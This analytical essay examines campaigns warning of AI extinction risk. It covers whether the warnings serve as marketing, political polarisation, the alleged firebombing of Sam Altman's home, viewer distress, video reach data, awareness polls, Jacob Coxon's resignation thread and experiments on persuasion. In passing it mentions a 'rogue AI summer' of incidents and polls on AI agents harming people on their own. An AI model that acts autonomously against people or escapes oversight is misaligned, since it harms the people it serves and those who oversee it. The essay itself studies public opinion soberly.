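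People who give these warnings insist that they mean them, and some have resigned, which makes it unlikely that they are promoting their former employers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who still leads a safety team there, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Wright's *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that a few days later Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind and gave much the same warning.

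The sincerity of the warnings is a good answer to Tenbarge but not to Serazio, who accepts that the risks may be real and says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. A more useful way to assess his claim is to ask what companies would do if warnings of doom helped them sell AI.

If AI companies thought warnings of extinction helped sell their products, they would presumably use them in their advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. His examples show people using AI to organise a book club or help a child write a fan letter. Companies seem to prefer these more comforting messages when they pay to choose their own.

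Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. Build American AI planned to promote AI's "positive impact". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks warned in January 2026 that pessimism could cause the United States to lose the AI race. If these people thought that fear of AI was good for the industry, they would welcome anyone who spread the warnings for free, rather than spend a lot of money opposing them.

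Anthropic fits the theory better. Its leaders warn of catastrophe while selling a leading chatbot, and the company funds a group that wants more regulation. Rivals say such rules would favour Anthropic, which replies that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. A blogger at fromjason.xyz makes a broader version of this accusation, calling talk of doom a strategy to kill open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires. This theory is more about regulation than sales, and someone could believe it of Anthropic without believing it of the whole industry, which is mostly lobbying against more regulation.

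The marketing argument may be strongest when applied to investors. A company might want them to believe it is building something godlike while reassuring everyone else that it is building a helpful assistant. The commercials can't rule this out, because they're aimed at customers. A fairly simple experiment could test part of it by showing a warning about extinction to some investors but not others, then comparing how much each group would invest in an AI company.

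Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, asks why companies that believe in imminent extinction don't shut down their systems. One possible answer is that each expects its competitors to carry on, so stopping alone would ruin the company without saving anyone. This answer is coherent, but a company that didn't believe its own warnings would give the same excuse.

Most of these videos don't come from AI companies. ControlAI and MIRI have no chatbot to sell, and they want to stop the development of superintelligence. Their videos might still make AI look more impressive, as Serazio would predict, but the groups also use them to ask governments to take the product away. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the labs. He does see "a real risk" that many of them are too cosy with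 AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. That seems a more serious problem than free advertising, and campaigners can do something about it.

### Polarisation and civil rights

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it, and that this weakens the response to AI's effects on civil rights just when those effects need more attention.

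Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, told the same newspaper that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". All four, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank, had endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". American voters are also less divided on AI than politicians are on many issues, since majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say it is developing too fast.

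Both descriptions could be accurate. Hickok is talking about officials who have to vote on bills, and it's much easier to sign a declaration than to agree on a law. But it's hard to know how much of the division comes from the money. The Trump administration favoured light regulation for other reasons, including competition with China, and might have resisted the safety movement even if the movement had never paid YouTubers.

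Campaign spending in the midterms doesn't follow party lines neatly either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". AI donors were willing to use whatever divisions already existed. That may well make politics nastier, but it isn't the same as splitting the parties over AI.

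Hickok's concern about civil rights is harder to answer, because experiments on readers can't show how legislators divide their time. Funders of AI risk videos could reduce the conflict by supporting rules that serve both causes, such as independent audits.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 am on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set an exterior gate on fire. Police say he went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, less than an hour later. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling to the city to kill Altman. Nobody was injured.

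Prosecutors have published details of the suspect's apparent motive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". It called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and invited others to join. It also discussed "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint quoted by Fortune (2026).

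These remain allegations. Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and a local charge of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment, and a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The FBI called the attack planned and targeted, but the two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because people can plan while psychotic. Police were also trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and thought she might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

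Much less is known about where he got his ideas. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in his name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Justice Department's summary of the case doesn't mention online videos.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". If the document is genuine, fear of extinction was very probably part of the motive. But Lehane's accusation holds only if the suspect learned this fear from campaigners, rather than from senior people at AI companies who have said similar things, and would not have become violent over something else. The public evidence doesn't settle either point. Lehane also works for the company that was attacked, so he has every reason to be angry and some reason to want its critics to keep quiet.

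The critics' case doesn't depend on this one suspect, however. Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone might conclude that violence against them is self-defence. Campaigners make that conclusion more likely when they use villains to make a story more gripping. Ronny Fernandez's ban on incitement only partly addresses this, since a creator can fully comply with it and still leave a disturbed viewer believing that these people are enemies and that there is little time to stop them.

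More than a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anybody, which suggests that the belief very rarely leads to violence. But a campaign that reaches tens of millions of people will also reach some whose mental illness makes them dangerous. The same is true of campaigns about abortion, war or climate change, and few people think we should stop discussing those subjects. It is more reasonable to demand that AI campaigners condemn violence in their videos, where such viewers might hear it, and not only in statements to journalists.

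### Distress

Viewers are far more likely to become anxious than violent. Some creators try to provoke strong feelings. Drew Spartz, for example, has moved Species towards narrative videos about how AI could take over, and told an audience in Berkeley that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

When Tenbarge shared a sceptical thread on Instagram about Coxon's resignation, she received a flood of messages, many from anxious people. She says such warnings have the effect of "terrorizing the public". The messages show that some people were frightened, but not how many, how badly or for how long. They came from followers of a journalist who criticises the industry, after a widely reported resignation, so they tell us little about a typical viewer of an AI risk video.

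Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade describes a happier response when he tells strangers in bars, airports and Ubers that "I think we might all die". He says they usually swear and ask to hear more. But the curiosity people show when talking to a friendly researcher may not last into the night, and someone who sees the same message while scrolling alone has nobody to ask about it.

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI risk videos cause lasting distress. Surveys that ask whether people are "concerned" don't help much, because concern can mean anything from a passing opinion to lost sleep. A useful study would measure viewers' anxiety before a video, just afterwards and a few weeks later, and compare it with that of people who watched something else. It would also need to examine the worst-affected viewers separately, since the average effect could be small even if a few people were severely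 distressed.

Vague warnings may be particularly distressing. According to Fortune (2026), the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" instead of giving specific examples of negligence that someone could correct. Lorenz expected this to increase public anxiety and lead to "terrible policy". Coxon appealed mainly to fellow AI researchers, which left everyone else with little to do. A longer explainer has time to cover what is wrong and who could fix it, which a short clip predicting the end of the world may not.

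## How far the content reaches and whether awareness has risen

*Memes > Doom* (2026), from the Substack newsletter Free Systems, analyses about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos with more than 2 billion views in total, and suggests that warnings of extinction are a very small part of what people see online about AI. It is the most direct check so far on the assumption, which supporters and critics of these campaigns both tend to make, that such warnings are a noticeable part.

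### What people see about AI

The researchers collected videos posted in 2026 that matched keywords for positive or negative feelings about AI. They transcribed the videos automatically and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, classify them. The models first removed irrelevant videos and judged whether the rest embraced or resisted AI, then rechecked those judgements more strictly, and finally assigned each video a topic from a fixed list. The researchers used hand-checked samples to set the minimum confidence for a classification. They weighted topics by views, so one video with a million views counted as much as a hundred with ten thousand each.

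| Embracing AI | Share | Resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Content that embraced AI outweighed content that resisted it by about 3 to 1. If that ratio refers to views, the content resisting AI got a quarter of them. Existential risk made up 8% of that quarter, which is 2% of the total, or at most 40 million of the 2 billion views. Campaigners weren't responsible for all of those views. Many of the most popular videos about existential risk were clips of famous people such as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI. One video warned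 that AI "can be very demonic".

Readers raised two good objections to the study. First, it classified what creators said, not how audiences responded, so a video with 2 million views counts as embracing AI even if the comments are full of people calling it slop. Second, creators may post a lot of AI content because it's cheap to make, which would tell us little about what the public thinks.

The other objection was to counting memes, since someone who posts a clip of AI-generated dancing pandas has used AI but hasn't expressed an opinion on it. Excluding memes and effects lowers the ratio from 3:1 to about 1.7:1, and excluding creative tools as well lowers it to roughly 1.3:1. Free Systems partly accepts this objection and prefers to call the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" rather than positive and negative. The choice of keywords also affected the mix of videos found.

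A topic's share of videos is also a poor guide to how much people care about it. Energy and data centres made up only 6% of the resisting content, yet *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites polls in which at least 71% of respondents opposed a local data centre. People may have formed that view from local news and electricity bills instead of TikTok, and they could have heard about extinction elsewhere too.

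### Counting videos or counting channels

Campaigners' own figures make the subject look much more widely watched. Five videos mentioned earlier, from AI in Context, Species and ControlAI's partners, have about 26 million views in total, nearly two-thirds of the 40 million implied for all the existential risk videos in the sample combined. But more than half of those 26 million views are of videos from 2025, which Free Systems left out.

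Adding up whole channels makes the total larger still, because it includes a creator's posts from every year and on every subject. Michaël Trazzi's most popular early clips were about ChatGPT logs and flattering chatbots, so the total for that account would greatly overstate how often people heard about extinction. Counting individual videos avoids this but misses any that don't match the keywords. It could also leave out an even-handed explainer, such as a SciShow episode, because the video neither embraces nor resists AI.

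The two methods also differ in that a channel count gives a total, while Free Systems gives a share of everything in its sample. Forty million views would be a very good result for almost any campaign but could still be a tiny part of what people watch about AI.

Better data may be coming. Tina Law, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025, according to the university. She also plans to analyse the videos and their comments, and the comments should give some evidence of how viewers respond.

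### From 7% to 34%

The Existential Risk Observatory has been surveying Americans about human extinction since December 2022. Participants list three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question doesn't mention AI, so it can't prompt people to name it. The Observatory counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology".

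The share who named AI has risen in every survey, reaching 34% in the latest, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. About 300 people took part each time, so some of the change could be luck. The latest survey's 95% margin of error is about 5.4 percentage points. This is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300), where 0.34 is the share who named AI, 0.66 is the share who didn't, and 300 is the number of people.

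| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error | Change | Margin of error for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 | ±7.2 |

The margin of error for a change between two surveys is larger than for either survey alone, because both are uncertain. For the last rise it is √(4.8² + 5.4²), or about 7.2 points. The 10-point rise exceeds this, and if nothing had changed, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. The true rise among people like those surveyed could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

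The Observatory also says that awareness is rising faster than before, though it calls this more speculative. Awareness rose by about 1.2 points a month between the last two surveys, compared with less than half a point a month over the previous 20 months. But with samples this small, the difference between those rates could easily be due to chance.

"Aware" is also a slightly misleading label. It includes someone who lists robots third as an afterthought, but not someone who has read three books on AI risk and thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely. The question measures how readily AI comes to mind as one of the main threats, which is arguably closer to what campaigners want to change.

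Otto, who writes up the surveys for the Observatory, calls the method rough. Some participants clearly don't take every question seriously, and some contradict themselves. Otto therefore doesn't consider any single percentage very meaningful, but thinks the upward trend is real.

### Who answers online surveys

The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling, and the Observatory did not sample the population at random. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in paid studies. These people probably spend more time online than average, and so see more about AI. Surveying 3,000 of them instead of 300 would shrink the margin of error without making the sample more representative.

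Other surveys suggest that a panel with too many young people and AI users would overstate the national figure, perhaps by a lot. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 21% of adults under 30 chose AI or robots as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

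Pollsters can reduce the problem by recruiting people at random and weighting the answers to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did both for its survey of 1,330 adults on attitudes to AI (*AI Topline*, 2026). Weighting makes the results less precise, and the survey's margin of error of 3.5 percentage points is the same as for a simple random sample of about 790 people. The Observatory doesn't mention any weighting.

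If Prolific's users differ from the public in the same way every year, the trend in awareness could be right even though the level is wrong. But the panel may have changed. If it has gained many people who use AI at work, for instance, measured awareness would rise without anybody changing their mind.

YouGov asks people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. About 17% chose AI or robots in 2023, according to Rethink Priorities (2024), and 16% did in August 2025. The Observatory's figure doubled from 12% to 24% between April 2023 and December 2025, so the two series show different trends for most of that period.

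The difference in the questions may explain some of this. A list reminds people of asteroids and pandemics, which they may then choose over AI as one of their three answers. August 2025 was also too early to capture the latest rise recorded by the Observatory, which matters most for judging the funded campaigns.

Concern about AI ending the human race hasn't risen steadily either. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023. The figure was 36% in a late 2024 survey, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov then reported an increase after March 2025. The polls suggest that concern rose after ChatGPT's release, fell, and then rose again, a less regular pattern than the Observatory's curve.

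### What else could have caused the rise

Suppose that awareness really did rise by 10 points between December 2025 and the summer of 2026. The funded videos were spreading at the time, but so was a great deal else:

- AI systems became much more capable, and more people used them at work. Otto's own guess is that faster progress helped cause the rise.
- There were alarming incidents, such as the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Otto also credits what the Observatory calls the "rogue AI summer".
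- News coverage of AI was heavy.
- *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas in March. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, complained that the film gave Eliezer Yudkowsky equal standing with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. If so, it may have been particularly good at making extinction seem a respectable worry.
- People were turning against AI for other reasons. The share of Americans who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, and nearly eight in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

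A rough calculation suggests that videos were not the main direct cause of the rise. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a 10-point rise means about 27 million more people naming AI. If each of the 40 million views of existential risk videos implied by the Free Systems sample came from a different American adult, and one in ten of them named AI as a result, that would add 4 million people, or about 1.5 points. Both assumptions are very generous, though the sample doesn't include every video. Videos could have had a larger indirect effect if viewers told their friends or if journalists began covering the subject.

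YouGov (2023) found that the share of Britons naming AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction jumped by 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking. ChatGPT had recently become popular, and senior figures in AI had signed a public statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The rise came without a large video campaign, as few organisations were paying YouTubers to talk about extinction at the time.

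The causes also affect one another. An incident leads to news stories, which make people curious, and curious people watch videos. More views would then be a result of rising awareness as much as a cause of it. Asking survey participants what they have watched wouldn't show which caused which, because people who are already worried are more likely to click.

A campaign could get much better evidence by promoting its videos in only some cities, chosen at random, then asking people in all the cities the Observatory's question. None of the campaigns described so far appears to have done this. The Observatory has tested particular articles and videos by questioning people before and after seeing them, but these tests can't show what caused a change across the country.

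Any explanation also has to account for why worry rose only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, found that the share of liberals worried about this had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The videos may have mostly reached liberals or only persuaded them. But the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI could also have made liberals more suspicious of it, independently of the videos.

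### Jacob Coxon's thread

The most widely seen warning of 2026 was a thread on X in which Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The thread was not part of a funded campaign. It drew over 110 million views within days, about 11 times as many as 80,000 Hours had reported for its most popular video.

These figures aren't strictly comparable. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, even if they scroll past it or have seen it before. Lichtenberg at one point mistakenly treats the views as "over 100 million accounts", but one account can supply many views. Comparisons with other posts on X are safer. Jan Leike's similar thread in 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in 48 hours.

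Coxon was less senior than Leike and wasn't making a new argument, but this thread did much better than Leike's, partly because colleagues backed it up. Axios reported that the story became "vastly more explosive" when Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. It's harder to dismiss a resignation as a personal grievance when people who have stayed say the same thing.

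The story then moved quickly from X to the press and politicians. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered it, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. By 13 September, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide had published *How AI 'Could kill us all'* to explain why "suddenly, everyone is talking about AI killing us".

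Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. When Hinton resigned in 2023, most people were still amazed by ChatGPT, and data centres weren't a political issue. Polls show that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September there was a large audience ready to believe the worst of AI companies. This explanation fits the order of events, but Sharma's warning came during the same shift in opinion and spread much less widely.

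Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, an idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Something arbitrary can start the process, such as which accounts share a post first. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether the warning was right.

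If luck matters this much, campaigners can't expect to repeat Coxon's success by copying the thread. They also can't arrange the most important part, an insider giving up a job at a leading AI company. Explainers may still be useful after such an event, when many people suddenly want to understand the issue. Campaigners might say that years of outreach had prepared the audience, and they could be right, but Lichtenberg credits data centres.

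### The polls before and after

Polls taken after the thread found a lot of worry, but it's hard to tell how much of it was new. The Observatory's 34% figure was already public by the end of August, so Coxon can't have caused that rise.

Comparing different polls can be misleading. In October 2025, 53% of adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles notes. In the poll of registered voters from May and June 2026 that Jain reported, only 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Concern almost certainly didn't halve in eight months. The results differ by 26 points because the pollsters asked different people different questions.

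Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published a week after the thread, could also be misread as evidence of a 10-point rise since October. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and probably about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk, which they can do without thinking the disaster likely.

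Other polls that month also found widespread concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development rather than stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The thread could explain a rapid rise in concern, but so could the incidents over the summer.

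The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked the same question in March and September. In Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three weeks after the thread, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Neither the thread, one of the most widely seen posts ever written about AI, nor the summer's incidents had a visible effect on this measure.

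The thread may still have affected beliefs about extinction, because people can think AI might kill everyone one day and also find it useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about future AI systems threatening human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This question is more relevant, but the release gives no earlier figure for comparison. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

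It's also unclear whether the thread made AI a higher political priority. In early October most voters thought President Trump's administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). But voters can want more regulation without ranking AI above the economy or healthcare. In the poll that Jain reported, three months before the thread, only 6% had named AI as one of their top two issues. Asking that question again would show whether this has changed.

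## Whether watching changes minds

To measure a persuasion effect, the change in belief that a message causes, researchers have to compare people who saw the message with similar people who didn't. Polls taken before and after a viral thread can't isolate this effect, because too much else happens in between. Researchers should decide at random who sees the message, since people who choose to watch are often already interested. The control group should watch something else, so that both groups experience being in a study. Everyone should answer the same questions again weeks later, because campaigners need changes that last.

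Testing an AI risk video this way wouldn't be very expensive. A researcher could randomly assign 2,000 people to watch either AI in Context's retelling of *AI 2027* or a video about volcanoes, then question both groups that day and a month later. Nobody appears to have published such a test by early December 2026. Most of the available studies either lack a control group or cover something other than AI risk.

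### The Observatory's early tests

The Existential Risk Observatory was among the first to test how media coverage of AI risk affects public opinion. In its first round, in December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants listed three possible causes of human extinction, as in the Observatory's awareness surveys, and estimated the probability that AI would cause it.

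On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up after seeing the item, ranging from 26% to 64% across surveys. The average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did somewhat better than articles.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second round in April 2023 with 350 Americans, again 50 for each item, and added a question about how concerned they were.

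| Item | Added AI or moved it up | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in average concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | – | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

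The Observatory suggests that trusted sources are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with just under 60% for Fox News. But the Fox video raised the average extinction estimate about as much as The Economist did. The groups are also too small for a detailed ranking, since a figure near 50% from 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The gap between The Economist and Fox is just large enough to be unlikely by chance, while the gap between The Economist and CNN is two people.

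Longer articles tended to have more effect, and so did longer videos, though the trend for videos was weaker. This is some of the only evidence about AI content that supports depth. It isn't strong, because longer articles may also be better written or come from more trusted publications, and a Washington Post article had much less effect than a Salon article of similar length.

The bigger problem is that someone who has just read an article about AI killing everyone, and is then asked what might cause human extinction, will probably think of AI even if the article was unconvincing. The Observatory also counted people who moved AI up their list without subtracting those who moved it down, so random changes in people's answers would have looked like success. It had no control group to show how large this error was, and it didn't ask participants again later. The tests do show that people could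 take in the argument from a single item, at a time when few of them would have named AI unprompted.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%.

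Most attendees' answers didn't change, even though the median rose by 20 points. They picked one of seven ranges, and the median moved from the midpoint of one range, 40–60%, to the midpoint of the next, 60–80%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

It is hard to say how other people would respond, because this audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll with the same wording. The surveys may also overstate how persuasive the talk was, because another 40 people answered only the first one, and some of them may have left because they disliked the talk.

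Asking the same question twice can affect the answers too. After the first survey, people know what to listen for. Some will repeat their original answer to be consistent, which hides real changes in opinion. Others may take the second survey as a hint that their answer should have changed.

A related problem is the demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the researchers want. That answer was easy to guess here, because the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers, had just spent an hour arguing for it. Kestin and Soares note that anonymous polling reduces this pressure but can't remove it. They calculate that the results are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. That all but rules out chance, but a demand effect would also push answers upwards.

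The best sign of real persuasion is that estimates rose among newcomers but not among experts. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This is roughly what one would expect if the talk gave newcomers information that the experts already had. But newcomers may also be more inclined to defer to a speaker, and these groups are tiny.

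The organisers could easily have used a better design. They could have randomly assigned half the audience to answer only on the way in and half only on the way out, so that nobody saw the question twice at the event. To reduce demand effects, they could have asked again a month later as part of a survey on several subjects.

### Randomised tests of AI messages

The best evidence that messages about extinction change beliefs comes from Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which used random assignment and a control group. But the effect was small, and the experiments measured it just after participants had read the headlines. Other experiments have also used alarming articles. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is one of them, but it is mainly about wording.

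One registered experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, comes close to the right design for testing whether videos change minds. It randomly assigns people to one of three videos, including one on how technology can replace workers and a control video on the Coase theorem in economics. But it is about jobs, and its results do not appear to be available yet.

Engagious's dial tests can help a campaign find sentences people like, but someone can like a sentence without changing their mind. Campaigners have to use research on other political subjects to estimate how much a video changes people's views.

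### Video against text

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether video is more convincing than writing, with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips in total. One experiment used political advertisements on subjects such as healthcare and the minimum wage, and the other used popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each of three or four messages, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript or receive nothing.

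Video was clearly better than text at convincing people that an event had happened. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, this meant believing that he had really said it. Video's advantage was 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. It was only slightly better than text at getting people to agree with the message, by 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of public opinion to about the 54th percentile.

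Michaël Trazzi's podcast clips are excellent evidence that Sam Altman made a claim, but viewers can be certain he made it and still think he is wrong or trying to sell them something.

Reading a transcript also moved attitudes, by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with receiving nothing, so watching the clips moved them by about 0.15 and 0.25. The first experiment also asked people how important each subject was compared with other issues, a measure very close to salience. A single clip raised this by 0.15 and a transcript by 0.11. This should encourage campaigners who think the public already agrees with them and only needs to care more. However, people answered right after watching, when the subject was bound to seem more important than usual.

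People scrolling through a feed may stop for a video but not for an article. This may be video's main advantage, and these experiments leave it out. But participants had to prove that they could see and hear a test clip before taking part, so they were probably paying more attention than the average viewer of the *AI 2027* video, who watched 29% of it according to Messinger.

Newer technology hasn't obviously made video more powerful. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video about international relations with three written versions of the material, one of them illustrated. The researchers were surprised that the video did not produce the strongest emotional responses.

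### Following new creators for months

Most experiments show people one message, whereas followers of a creator may see hundreds. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, studied this during the 2024 US election campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and randomly assigned many of them to groups that the researchers encouraged to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December:

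- One group's creators were progressives who mostly covered politics. About 77% of their videos were political.
- Another group's creators were progressives who mostly posted about subjects such as food, fashion or comedy, with politics in about 20% of their videos.
- A third group's creators almost never discussed politics.

Further groups received either progressive messages by text and email or nothing at all.

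The mostly apolitical creators belonged to a fellowship run by the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten fact-checked videos on subjects such as health costs and climate change. Two of the study's authors were connected with the initiative but had no access to the data.

Recommendations alone increased viewing only modestly, so the researchers also offered some participants nine quizzes about their creators, with $20 for each one they passed. The main results come from these participants, who reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group.

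Shortly before the election, people following either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people following the non-political creators. This was partly because the non-political group had become more conservative. The researchers think this group was spending more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well. In January, when participants chose causes to donate to, the progressive creators' followers still favoured liberal causes by about 10 percentage points more than either the non-political group or the people who had received nothing. But the researchers found no increase in voting, protesting or other political activity.

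The mostly apolitical creators were about as persuasive overall as the political ones, though they posted fewer political videos, roughly 23 each compared with 148. If the overall effects were equal, each political video from an apolitical creator had about six times the effect. Followers also rated the apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was greatest among people who felt most connected to their creators.

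This is the best support so far for the idea behind Plz Don't Kill Us and ControlAI's sponsorships, that people are more open to a message from someone they follow for other reasons. But the researchers didn't vary how many political videos a given creator posted. If the first few videos on a subject have most of the effect, 148 videos might persuade people little more than 23 would, whoever made them, and trust in the creator wouldn't explain the result. The fellowship also lasted a year, and its creators chose their own issues from a list and discussed them in their own way, so a single sponsored episode may not work as well.

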